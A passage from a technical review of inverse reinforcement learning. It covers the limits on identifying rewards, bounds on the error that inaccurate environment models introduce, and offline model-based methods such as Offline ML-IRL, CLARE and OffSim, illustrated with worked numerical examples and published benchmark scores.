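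With a larger mismatch, the rewards need not be so extreme. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground may be slippery, so that an attempt to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so an expert would act the same under either. On dry ground, where every move is straight, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1.

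### The discount factor and the expert's behaviour

Even perfect dynamics would not be enough for a guarantee, because Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the discount factor, which researchers often choose fairly arbitrarily. Suppose an agent can go directly to its destination or stop on the way, and we add 99 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel. With 0.95, they make the stop 4 points more attractive.

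Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter, and any finite set of demonstrations contains some. An expert who very slightly prefers the crossing acts almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers the detour, but their rewards are opposites. Skalse and Abate accept that experts with almost no preferences are unlikely, but they show that ruling out small rewards does not help, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward without strengthening the preference behind it.

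A wrong guess about how random the expert's choices are does no harm by this measure, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems concern guarantees. A single pair of rewards that look alike and are far apart is enough to break one, even if almost every other pair is fine. The theorems also assume unlimited data and place no restriction on the reward. An algorithm that favours small numbers would not choose 209 and −1,791 when 7 and 7 fit equally well, and in this case 7 and 7 would produce the right behaviour in reality. (The examples here also take it that the expert knows the true dynamics, which real experts may not.)

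Skalse and Abate (2024) partly answer this objection in a longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For every true reward, not just unusual ones, another reward produces the same behaviour under one set of dynamics but ranks policies very differently under another. That makes the result harder to dismiss as a curiosity, but it does not show that a practical algorithm would pick the bad reward. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong assumptions about human decision-making led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumptions improved. This suggests that improving a model is worthwhile even without a worst-case guarantee.

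There is little direct evidence about the effect of wrong dynamics. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested offline methods on simulated robots, with random penalties representing rare, catastrophic failures at high speed. The model-based method of Zeng and colleagues performed poorly. The paper attributes this to the method's environment model, which was learned from data on agents that ignored risk and so did not match the cautious experts. This is plausible, but the paper also attributes another method's poor results to its assumption that experts care only about average returns. The method of Zeng and colleagues makes the same assumption, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

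### Possible ways out

Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards under consideration. The crossing example shows how much this can help. If the pit's value is the only unknown, any estimate of the success rate above 0.85 ranks the two routes correctly. Even an estimate of 0.899 doesn't guarantee the right ranking if the goal's value is also unknown. The restriction requires knowing in advance that the true reward is in the restricted class.

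One natural restriction is to make the reward depend only on the state and action, as in the formulas for maximum-entropy IRL given earlier. Two different rewards of this type can never be S′-redistributions of each other, so the proof above no longer applies. In their synthesis, Skalse and Abate say that this may restore some robustness but that the overall picture is mostly unchanged. The form of potential shaping for these rewards helps to explain why:

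r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a)

The formula now contains an average over next states, so changing the dynamics still changes which rewards the analyst can distinguish using the behaviour. The restriction doesn't help the analyst in the crossing example either. If the agent receives the 10 or the −20 one step later, for being in the goal or the pit, these are ordinary state rewards, and without discounting every number in the table stays the same.

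Rewards that depend only on the state can be unique up to a constant, but according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, this requires a condition on the dynamics, roughly that different actions have sufficiently different consequences. A convention, such as setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, can also make the answer unique. But a unique answer can still be wrong, as the inferred penalty of 5 was. Similarly, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), when the assumptions about the expert are wrong, the procedure still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the expert's.

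The other suggestion is to use a weaker measure of error. The STARC distance reflects the worst possible loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. With a pit penalty of 5, the distance is 1, its maximum, yet an agent that always crosses averages 7 per trip, compared with 8 for the detour. A user who can accept losing one point may not need the ranking to be right, and bounds on such a loss can shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate also propose asking whether the reward is close to the true one with high probability, instead of in every case.

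Recent work has made more progress on non-uniqueness than on wrong models. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove the ambiguity. Its method collects expert demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then repeatedly collects more under whichever set should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the worst loss across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. A project with only a fixed log cannot choose which demonstrations to collect, but its log may happen to cover several environments.

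The method takes the dynamics of each environment as known. In the crossing example, suppose the expert also uses a second crossing, with the same goal and pit but a 95% success rate. Its value is 8.5, and the two values together determine both unknowns:

0.9g + 0.1x = 7 and 0.95g + 0.05x = 8.5, so g = 10 and x = −20

Now suppose the analyst believes the success rates are 85% and 90%. The same calculation gives rewards of 11.5 for the goal and −18.5 for the pit. Both look nearly right, but they give the crossing that really succeeds 90% of the time an expected value of 8.5, so the agent prefers it to the detour.

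## How accurate the environment model has to be

Skalse and Abate proved that a model with any error, however small, cannot guarantee a nearly correct reward. Weaker guarantees, which limit either how badly the learned reward explains the expert's choices or how much return a policy loses, can still hold with some model error. That error must be much smaller when the agent has to plan far ahead.

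### Model error in the likelihood

Zeng and colleagues judge a reward by how well it predicts the expert's actions. For each θ, they compute the softmax policy π_θ in the environment model P̂, then sum the discounted log-probabilities that π_θ assigns to the expert's actions. The total, L(θ), is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations.

The derivation of the reward gradient cancelled most of the V terms in this sum by assuming that the expert's next states follow the same dynamics that went into Q. With a learned model they don't, because Q comes from P̂ and the expert's next states come from the real dynamics P. The cancellation leaves a remainder:

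L(θ) = L̂(θ) + γ/(1 − γ) · E[Σ V(s′) (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a))]

The sum is over next states s′, and the average is over the states and actions in the expert's occupancy measure. The surrogate L̂(θ) is the expert's total discounted reward minus the value of the starting state. (Zeng and colleagues also add a penalty for model uncertainty to every reward.) The surrogate is convenient to maximise because its gradient is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the policy's. The method leaves out the remainder because it contains the unknown P.

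The remainder multiplies value by model error. Confusing two equally good outcomes therefore costs nothing, while a small error in the chance of a disaster can cost a lot. In the crossing example, the expert crosses 27% of the time, and the analyst assumes a success rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9. With a goal worth 10 and a pit worth x, the remainder for this single undiscounted choice is

0.27 × [10 × (0.8 − 0.9) + x × (0.2 − 0.1)] = 0.27 × (0.1x − 1)

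Because this depends on x, leaving it out changes which x fits best. L is highest at x = −5 and L̂ at x = −9.3, the two wrong answers found earlier. Setting x to −9.3 lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.06 per choice.

Zeng and colleagues limit the size of the remainder by replacing V with the largest value it could have, C_v:

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ γC_v/(1 − γ) · E[‖P̂ − P‖₁]

The distance ‖P̂ − P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 2, and for the crossing it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The average is again weighted by the expert's visits, so an error in a state the expert never reaches does not count.

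C_v can be large. It equals (C_r + C_u + log |A|)/(1 − γ), where C_r is the largest reward, C_u the largest uncertainty penalty, |A| the number of actions and γ the discount factor. If C_r and C_u are 1 and the average distance is 0.01, then for the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis work, the surrogate could be wrong by up to 4.7 when γ is 0.9. This bound is useful because guessing doses at random scores −32 and perfect prediction scores 0. When γ is 0.99, the bound is useless because the possible error is 517, which is more than the difference between random guessing, at −322, and perfect prediction.

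These figures assume that treatment never ends. The sepsis records last at most 18 steps, and repeating the calculation over that length with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a possible error of about 7, compared with −53 for random guessing. A short episode reduces the possible error because it limits how many steps a model error can affect, whatever the discount factor.

### How much data the model needs

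With discrete states, the simplest environment model counts how often each next state followed each state and action. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Zeng and colleagues combine this with the bound above. Their requirement is

number of transitions ≥ 4γ²C_v²c² · |Ω| · |S_E| · ln(|Ω|/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

Ω is the set of state-action pairs the expert visits, S_E is the set of states the expert visits, and c is a constant slightly above 1. If the records cover the pairs in Ω evenly, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that maximises the surrogate has a log-likelihood within ε of the best possible.

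Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the data requirement 12,100-fold if everything else stays fixed. A factor of 121 comes from γ²/(1 − γ)², which rises from 81 to 9,801, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from C_v, which contains 1/(1 − γ). But L now adds up ten times as many effective steps, so a fairer comparison might keep the average error per step the same. This lets ε grow tenfold, which reduces the increase to 121-fold.

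Suppose the model uses 200 patient states, as Bovenzi and colleagues did, and clinicians use ten of the 25 dose combinations in each. To get the distance down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the corresponding formula for model error requires about 360,000 records of each state-dose pair, or 720 million in total. Tan and colleagues had fewer than half a million. The total is so large partly because the formula allows any of the 200 states to follow any other. If only five could follow each pair, and the analyst knew which, the total would fall to 18 million, still far more than Tan and colleagues had. The formula is more useful for comparing designs, such as a coarser set of states or a shorter horizon, than for deciding whether a dataset is large enough.

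Zeng and colleagues stress that the data need to cover only what the expert does, not every possible state and action. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a softmax expert takes every action occasionally. Strictly speaking, Ω therefore includes every action in every state that any policy could reach. The average in the error bound still helps, because it gives very little weight to actions the expert almost never takes.

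### From model error to lost return

A good likelihood doesn't directly tell a user how well a policy will perform. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the loss of return instead. In their set-up, an expert acts under one set of transition dynamics, and a learner trains under another. The learner knows exactly how often the expert visits each state and finds the most random policy that reproduces those frequencies in its own environment. Viano and colleagues compare this policy with the one that the same method would learn from an expert in the learner's environment. Measured there by the true reward, the loss is at most

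γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the largest ℓ₁ distance between the two sets of dynamics for any state and action.

The rewards depend only on the state, so a policy that visits each state as often as the expert does earns the same return. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns available in the two environments. One wrong transition can change the value of what follows by up to d · R_max/(1 − γ), and the same error can recur at every step, so the bound has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

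For d = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. To keep the bound at a tenth of the highest return, d has to be below about 0.011 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.001 for 0.99.

Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and support this with a small example. The agent chooses once between a good action, which leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and a bad action, which leads to −1 instead. In the expert's environment the good action fails 0.5% of the time, so d is 0.01. In the learner's environment it never fails. To match the expert's state frequencies, the learner has to choose the bad action 0.5% of the time, deliberately reproducing failures that happened to the expert by chance.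 The resulting loss and the bound both grow in proportion to d, but the loss is 10 or 100 times smaller, depending on the discount factor.

A variation on the example comes much closer. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in a safe state, but at every step has a 0.5% risk of falling permanently to −1. As before, accidental falls happen only in the expert's environment, but the learner can fall on purpose.

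| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Bound on the loss | Loss with one risky choice | Loss with a risk at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 0.19 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 66 |

The bound is very loose for some problems and realistic for others. Errors in the model are dangerous when they involve a small, repeated chance of something irreversible, and these errors are easy to miss. If an action fails 0.5% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 200 records of it will contain no failures.

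The distance d is a maximum over every state and action, whereas Zeng and colleagues' bound uses an average. If a model is completely wrong about one state-action pair, where the expert spends 0.1% of the time, and perfect everywhere else, the average distance is 0.002 but the maximum is 2. That maximum makes Viano and colleagues' bound 180 on a scale of 10. This caution is appropriate if the pair might hide a better route that the expert could not use, but it makes the bound impossible to check from a log that doesn't cover every pair.

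In an offline project, the policy is trained in the model, but the loss that matters occurs in reality. The maximum model error is often too strict a standard here. A policy that matches the expert's state frequencies in the model gets the same return there as the expert got in reality. Any shortfall in reality therefore comes from the difference between the policy's own returns in the model and in reality. That difference depends on the model's errors for the actions the policy takes in the states the expert visits, so a project can concentrate its checks on those state-action pairs. This argument requires an exact match, which may be impossible in a poor model. For instance, no policy can match the expert if every action in the model risks an outcome that the expert always avoided.

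### Sets of compatible rewards under partial coverage

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, handle gaps in the data differently, by looking for the feasible reward set rather than a single reward. This set contains every reward for which the expert's policy earns the highest possible return from the starting states. Earlier work required the expert to be optimal in every state, including those the expert never reaches, but what the expert would do there cannot be inferred from a log with partial coverage.

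The newer definition still depends on where untried actions lead, so even unlimited data of the same kind may not determine the set of rewards. Lazzati and colleagues estimate an inner set within it and an outer set around it. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from such data.

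Suppose an expert always takes the detour, which is worth 8, and records of other people's attempts show only that the crossing's success rate is between 85% and 95%. If the goal is worth 10, a pit penalty of 30 or more keeps the detour best across the whole range, so it is certainly compatible with the expert's behavior. A penalty below 3.3 makes the crossing better even at 85%, so it is certainly incompatible. The records can't determine whether penalties in between are compatible, including the true penalty of 20. More records would narrow the range of success rates, but even if the rate were known to be exactly 90%, every penalty of 10 or more would remain compatible.

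The paper's algorithm, PIRLO, applies this test to any proposed reward. For each state the expert reaches, it calculates the lowest return that the expert's action could have and the highest return that each alternative could have, across all dynamics within the data's margin of error. If the expert's lowest return is at least as high as every alternative's highest return in all of these states, the reward belongs to the inner set. The test for the outer set compares the expert's highest return with each alternative's lowest. PIRLO may use different dynamics for the two sides of a comparison, which keeps the calculation fast but leaves more rewards undecided.

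Lazzati and colleagues use two datasets, one from the expert and one from a policy that also tries other actions. The expert data only have to show what the expert does in each state. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it. The second dataset has to be much larger because it determines how accurately the dynamics can be estimated. One term in the amount of data PIRLO requires grows with H⁶/(ρ_min ε²), where H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is the permitted error in the reward sets, and ρ_min is the lowest probability with which the second policy reaches any of the expert's state-action pairs. Doubling the number of steps could multiply this term by 64. The requirement is an upper bound, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could need less data.

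The second dataset matters because, if the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Such a reward cannot represent a sacrifice, like an unpleasant treatment that improves health later. It does little more than label the expert's actions as good, so the result is close to behaviour cloning. In the crossing example, if nobody has ever crossed, the crossing might always succeed, so no reward that values the goal at 10 is certain to be compatible. Once the data show where an alternative action leads, and the outcome differs from that of the expert's action, the inner set can include rewards under which the expert gives up something now for something better later.

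### Measured effects of model error

Experiments suggest that returns decline more steadily than the worst cases allow. Viano and colleagues tested standard maximum-entropy IRL on small grids where some moves, up to 20% for the expert, were replaced by jumps to a random cell. Returns fell roughly in proportion to the gap between the expert's noise and the learner's. With no noise for the learner and 20% for the expert, d is just under 0.4. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound would be almost 36 when the maximum possible return is 10, which is too loose to predict how well these policies would do.

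*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses an environment model both to shape the reward and to generate extra training data. The paper also tests how errors in the model affect performance, and reports a roughly linear relationship. This supports the bounds' linear dependence on model error. It doesn't test their constants, because the paper's own bound includes the number of states, which is infinite in continuous control tasks.

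Zhan and colleagues' tests on simulated robots give some idea of how much a poor environment model might lower performance. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, their method scored 6,510 without random disturbances, compared with 10,102 for a method that uses no environment model and 13,499 for the expert. They suspect that compounding model errors caused the shortfall. With random disturbances, however, their method scored 1,163, slightly above the other method and the expert.

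These results are only partly relevant to offline work. Zhan and colleagues' agent kept collecting real experience and updating its model, so it could correct errors that would persist offline. The model also affected both the reward and the policy's training, so it is impossible to tell from the final score how much the model's errors hurt performance by distorting the reward.

### Why these bounds do not guarantee the right reward

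None of this contradicts Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the bounds use a different measure of success. In Zeng and colleagues' guarantee, L(θ) scores a policy computed in the environment model, and the learned reward is compared with the best reward for that same model. If some reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly in that model, the gap in L is the discounted total of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned policy's choices are from the expert's. A gap of zero then means only that the reward and the model together produce the right behaviour, as the pit penalty of 5 did in the model with a success rate of 0.8. The surrogate's answer of 9.3 has a gap of only 0.06, and it makes the real crossing worth 8.07, slightly more than the detour.

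Zhan and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the expert in the real environment has a counterpart, within a bounded distance, that is compatible in the model. The proof keeps the value of each state fixed and changes the reward just enough to offset the change in dynamics. If the analyst estimates a success rate of 0.899, for example, the true rewards of 10 and −20 have a close counterpart in 10 and −19.7. But 209 and −1,791 fit the same behaviour, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will choose the closer pair.

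Limiting the size of the rewards helps. If the analyst requires both rewards to lie between −20 and 20, the real crossing is worth between 6.99 and 7.03 under every pair that fits at an assumed rate of 0.899, so the detour still correctly ranks higher. At an assumed rate of 0.8, pairs within the same limits can make the real crossing worth as much as 10.4. A more accurate model therefore gives better protection if the analyst can justify the limits. Two routes whose true values differ by only 0.01 could still be ranked in the wrong order, but choosing the wrong one would lose only 0.01 in value.

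The remaining risk is in reward transfer, which means using a learned reward to train a policy under different dynamics. Suppose the analyst takes the penalty of 5 to a second site, where the crossing actually succeeds only 80% of the time. The true value of crossing there is 4, so a softmax agent with the correct reward would cross on 2% of trips. With the learned reward, the crossing is worth 7, and the agent crosses on 27% of trips and falls into the pit on 5%. This happens even though the learned reward had a perfect likelihood at the original site and the model now matches the new site exactly. Anyone who replaces or corrects the model should therefore infer the reward again from the original demonstrations.

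## Learning the reward inside a model built from logged data

Inferring the reward again after every change to the environment model is practical only if the calculation can run without the deployment environment. Model-based offline inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) meets this condition because it fits an environment model to the logged data and runs the usual IRL loop inside that model. The main danger is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well by using the model's errors, which also distorts the inferred reward.

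### The steps of Offline ML-IRL

Offline ML-IRL, the method of Zeng and colleagues, uses one dataset of transitions (s, a, s′) from any source and another of expert trajectories.

1. Fit an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same transitions. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution for the next state.
2. Turn the ensemble's uncertainty into a penalty U(s, a), a number that is more negative where the predictions are less certain.
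3. Start with an arbitrary reward r_θ and improve the policy for a while inside the model, where each step earns r_θ(s, a) + U(s, a).
4. Roll out the policy in the model, and draw one trajectory from the expert's data.
5. Add up the discounted gradient of r_θ along each trajectory, subtract the policy's total from the expert's, and move θ a small step in that direction.
6. Return to step 3 with the new reward.

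If the reward is a weighted sum of features, step 5 is the same subtraction as in the vasopressor example. Zeng and colleagues used a neural network for the reward instead, so each update raises the reward along the expert's trajectory and lowers it along the policy's.

Finding the best policy after every reward update would take too long, so they trained the policy for only 20 simulated episodes each time. The reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to keep up, because otherwise step 5 compares the expert with an outdated policy. They prove that the average squared gradient over K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, down to a floor set by errors in the estimated action values. If the reward is linear in known features, a gradient of zero means no other reward does better on the surrogate objective. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* cautions that the method's guarantees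 do not extend directly to neural networks, which the experiments used throughout.

### How the penalty changes the reward

The penalty affects the learned reward as well as the policy. Consider again the expert who takes the crossing 27% of the time. Suppose the model has the correct success rate of 0.9, but crossings are rare in the log, so the method subtracts 2 from the crossing's value. To match the expert's choices, the crossing still has to be worth 7 after the penalty:

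0.9 × 10 + 0.1x − 2 = 7, so x = 0

The inferred reward for the pit is 0 instead of −20, because the penalty already accounts for the expert's reluctance to cross. The agent behaves correctly as long as the penalty stays in place. But if someone trains a policy on this reward without the penalty in an accurate simulator, the crossing is worth 9 and the agent takes it 73% of the time.

Anyone who shares a reward learned this way should therefore share the penalty too, or infer the reward again without the penalty. A large average penalty along the expert's trajectories is a warning sign. Collecting more transitions near the expert's behaviour reduces this penalty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that pessimism is separate from the underlying estimator and could be added to other IRL methods, but those methods would probably then have the same side effect.

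### Choosing the type and size of the penalty

An ensemble gives two main measures of uncertainty: how much each network predicts the next state will vary, and how much the networks' predictions of its average differ. Predicted variation can be high even for a well-documented action if its results are random, as with a drug that patients respond to very differently. Differences between the networks' predictions are a better sign of missing data because they tend to shrink as records accumulate.

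*MOPO* (2020), which introduced the policy-training method that Zeng and colleagues used, reports that penalties based on predicted variation and on disagreement performed similarly on standard robot data, and that both did much better than no penalty. The penalty based on predicted variation did better on tasks that took the policy outside the data.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on one dataset, tested them on data from other policies, and measured how well several penalties tracked the models' real errors. On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation with the true error was 0.78 for predicted variation, 0.79 for the largest disagreement between any two networks, and 0.82 for a standard deviation that combines variation and disagreement. Two likelihood-based measures, though more elaborate, had correlations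 of only 0.13 and 0.03.

Their second test was closer to the intended use. They trained policies without a penalty, selected those whose returns the model most overestimated, and replayed their actions in the true simulator. On HalfCheetah, the three better correlations fell to between 0.58 and 0.61, so the penalties were less reliable for the policies that most needed correcting. The correlations held up on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

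An ensemble cannot detect a danger that is missing from its data. If the records of a risky action happen to include no failures, every network in the ensemble can learn that the action is safe, so they will all agree. Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties can be low far from the logged data. This is useful when the model generalises correctly, but it means a low penalty does not show that the log covers an action.

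If the weight on the penalty is too small, the policy moves to states where the networks disagree much more than they do on the logged data, and if it is too large, the policy barely departs from the logged behaviour. Developers can check for both problems without the deployment environment by comparing the uncertainty along the policy's rollouts with the uncertainty on the logged data and along the expert's trajectories.

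Good settings are harder to find than these checks suggest. Lu and colleagues improved an existing method by 43% by changing one setting in the same way for every task, even though the method's developers had already searched for good values. Zeng and colleagues took their set-up from Lu and colleagues, who had used the same collection of simulated robot data, D4RL, but a hospital would have no such earlier work to borrow from.

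### Choosing the rollout length

Short rollouts limit the number of steps over which model errors can build up. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, used five steps, as did Ahn and colleagues in *OffSim*. The drawback is that the policy's training then depends heavily on estimates of what happens after the rollout ends. For a rollout of H steps, the estimated value of the starting state and action is

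predicted rewards for H steps + γᴴ × estimated value of the last state

With a discount factor of 0.99, the final value estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Like other offline value estimates, it tends to be too high when it is wrong.

Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts usually improved performance if the penalty was also larger. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dropped the penalty. Their method ends a rollout when the networks disagree by more than a threshold, such as the level that 99.9% of the logged data fall below. Rollouts typically lasted 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones, and it beat the best previous results on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed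 because they badly overestimated values.

Part of the advantage comes from experimenting after deployment. Ni and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two slot machines. The log covers only one of them, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent play the familiar machine forever. Their agent briefly tries the other and switches if it pays better. That is reasonable over 100 plays of a slot machine, but few hospitals would let a program try unfamiliar doses. Their datasets also included recorded rewards, so the results concern policy training, not how long rollouts affect a reward learned in the same model.

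In IRL, rollout length also affects the comparison with the expert. Yue and colleagues started each five-step rollout from a random logged state, which keeps even a poor policy close to logged behaviour. Such a policy can appear to match the expert over five steps but drift away over a longer rollout. A few longer rollouts from the usual starting states would reveal this drift, if the model is still reliable at that length.

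### Choosing the data

The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the data used to train the model can matter more than extra demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, they gave their method 5,000 steps of expert demonstrations and varied the other dataset. The method scored 7,641 with a million transitions from a half-trained policy (the "medium" dataset), 9,237 with the varied experience an agent had gathered during training, and 11,231 with the medium data plus a million transitions from an expert-level policy. With that last dataset, cutting the demonstrations to 1,000 steps lowered the score only to 10,812, and doubling them to 10,000 raised it only to 11,276. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, neither change made much difference.

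Extra data can also hurt performance. Yue and colleagues' method scored 1,714 on HalfCheetah with 5,000 expert samples alone. Adding 5,000 medium samples raised the score to 4,889, almost as good as adding 5,000 more expert samples. Adding 5,000 samples of random behaviour instead lowered it from 1,714 to 1,114. On Walker2d, though, random data slightly improved the result.

### CLARE: caution built into the reward

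CLARE, the method of Yue and colleagues, applies pessimism to the reward itself. It chooses r to minimise

E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_log[β · r] + E[r²]

The first term lowers the reward on the policy's rollouts in the model, and the second raises it on the expert's data. The last term keeps rewards small. The new part is β(s, a), a weight for each logged state-action pair. (The formula leaves out a scaling factor that equals 1 for the weights below.)

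The weights depend on whether the model's uncertainty about a pair is above or below a threshold. For an expert pair above the threshold, β is negative and exactly cancels the pair's contribution to the second term. CLARE then divides the lost weight equally among all pairs below the threshold, whether or not they came from the expert. Non-expert pairs above the threshold get no weight.

Suppose the log has 10,000 expert pairs and 10,000 other pairs, and the model is uncertain about 40% of each. CLARE removes 40% of the expert's weight and spreads it over the remaining 12,000 pairs, half of which are not the expert's. The policy's target is then 80% expert behaviour and 20% other behaviour. With 5,000 expert pairs, a million others and the same uncertainty, nearly 40% of the target comes from the others.

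The theory behind CLARE shows why it would drop expert data. Yue and colleagues bound the gap between the policy's return and the expert's by the sum of a term for model error and a term for departing from the expert. The first term is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance, which is half the ℓ₁ distance used earlier. When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so dropping an expert action lowers the bound if the model's error there exceeds the smallest error anywhere by more than about 0.01. When γ is 0.9, the error must exceed the smallest by more than about 0.11. The true error is unknown in practice, so CLARE uses the networks' predicted variation and a threshold that the user chooses.

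The threshold has a large effect on the score. On Walker2d with expert and random data, the score was 2,990 at a threshold of 0.6 and 1,083 at 0.8. The best threshold differed between tasks, and Yue and colleagues chose the highest-scoring one for each. An offline project cannot do this, because measuring these scores requires running the policies in the environment.

Building caution into the reward also makes it harder to interpret. A low value may mean either that the expert avoided an action or that the log contains little information about it. If a hospital later collects more records of a treatment, it has to learn the reward again to find out which explanation is right.

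### OffSim: training the model and reward against each other

OffSim, from Ahn and colleagues, trains the environment model and reward together, and trains the policy only afterwards. Its reward r(s, s′) depends on the current and next states but not on the action. The reward is chosen to minimise

E_model[r(s, s′)] − E_recorded[r(s, s′)] + ½r²

and the environment model to maximise

E_model[r(s, s′)] + α × (entropy of the predicted next state)

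These are the paper's equations 2 and 3, and equation 4 combines them into a single contest. The method takes a state, an action and the next state from the expert's data for E_recorded, and keeps the same state and action for E_model but draws the next state from the model.

Maximum-entropy IRL infers what the expert wants by comparing the expert with a rival policy, but OffSim's equations don't include one. Adding a bonus for any current state, such as normal blood pressure, changes both averages by the same amount, so we cannot tell from the data whether the expert values that state. A bonus for the next state changes them by different amounts only if the model predicts that state too often or too rarely. If the model is perfectly accurate, the two averages are equal for every reward, and the ½r² term sets the reward to zero.

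The entropy bonus prevents the model from becoming perfectly accurate. For discrete states, and ignoring the ½r² term, the contest has an exact solution:

r(s, s′) = α log p(s′ | s) + a constant for each s

Here p(s′ | s) is how often s′ follows s in the expert's data. These frequencies depend partly on the expert's choices, so the reward reflects more than realism. But a common outcome is not necessarily one the expert values. In the crossing example, the expert reaches the end of the detour 73% of the time, the goal 24% and the pit 3%. With α = 1, the goal's reward is 1.1 lower than the detour's, although the expert values the goal at 10 and the detour at 8. If a repair made the crossing completely safe, the expert would take it 88% of the time, but an agent with the learned reward would take it only 25%.

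The reward does not take the action as an input, so the contest does not penalise a model for ignoring actions, and the entropy bonus favours such a model. In the exact solution, the predicted next state is the same whichever recorded action the agent takes. A neural network may not reach this solution, but the equations do not encourage it to learn what different actions do. If a model ignored actions completely, the reward would give a policy no reason to prefer one action to another.

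OffSim also trains the policy with a behaviour-cloning regulariser, an extra term that pulls the policy towards the expert's recorded actions. Ahn and colleagues do not report the term's weight or test the method without it, so its contribution is unknown.

Another of their tests suggests that the regulariser's contribution is substantial. OffSim+, a version for mixed data, requires the average reward on expert data to exceed the average on other data by a margin, which gives the reward information about which behaviour is better. On HalfCheetah with expert and random data, the policy still scored 11,320 with a margin of zero, compared with 11,594 with the chosen margin. Ahn and colleagues describe a zero margin as treating the other data as expert data. If the reward barely separated expert from random behaviour, the policy must have learned the difference mostly from another source, probably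 the regulariser.

It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because behaviour cloning alone scored only 2,290 in the same study with 20,000 expert samples. Running OffSim once with the reward set to zero and once without the regulariser would help to separate the effect of the reward from that of the regulariser. Ahn and colleagues did test the reward on new data, where it averaged 0.998 for expert transitions and −0.28 for random ones. The reward can therefore distinguish the two sources it was trained to separate, but this is easier than ranking the behaviour of a new policy.

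### What the published comparisons show

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the same few simulated robots. The scores below are for HalfCheetah with mixed expert and medium data, where the expert scores about 12,200.

| Study | Data | Behaviour cloning | CLARE | Offline ML-IRL | OffSim+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium samples | 2,375 | 4,889 | – | – |
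| Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 steps of demonstrations and about 2 million other transitions | 4,472 | 623 | 11,231 | – |
| Ahn and colleagues | 10,000 expert and 10,000 medium samples | 2,426 | 4,770 | 9,468 | 11,620 |

CLARE's score ranges from 623 to 4,889. Zeng and colleagues suggest that when demonstrations are few and other data plentiful, CLARE imitates the whole mixture instead of the expert. The calculation above supports this, as does a comparison of results with 5,000 expert samples: CLARE scored 4,978 in Yue and colleagues' tests with 50,000 medium samples, but 841 in Zeng and colleagues' tests with a million.

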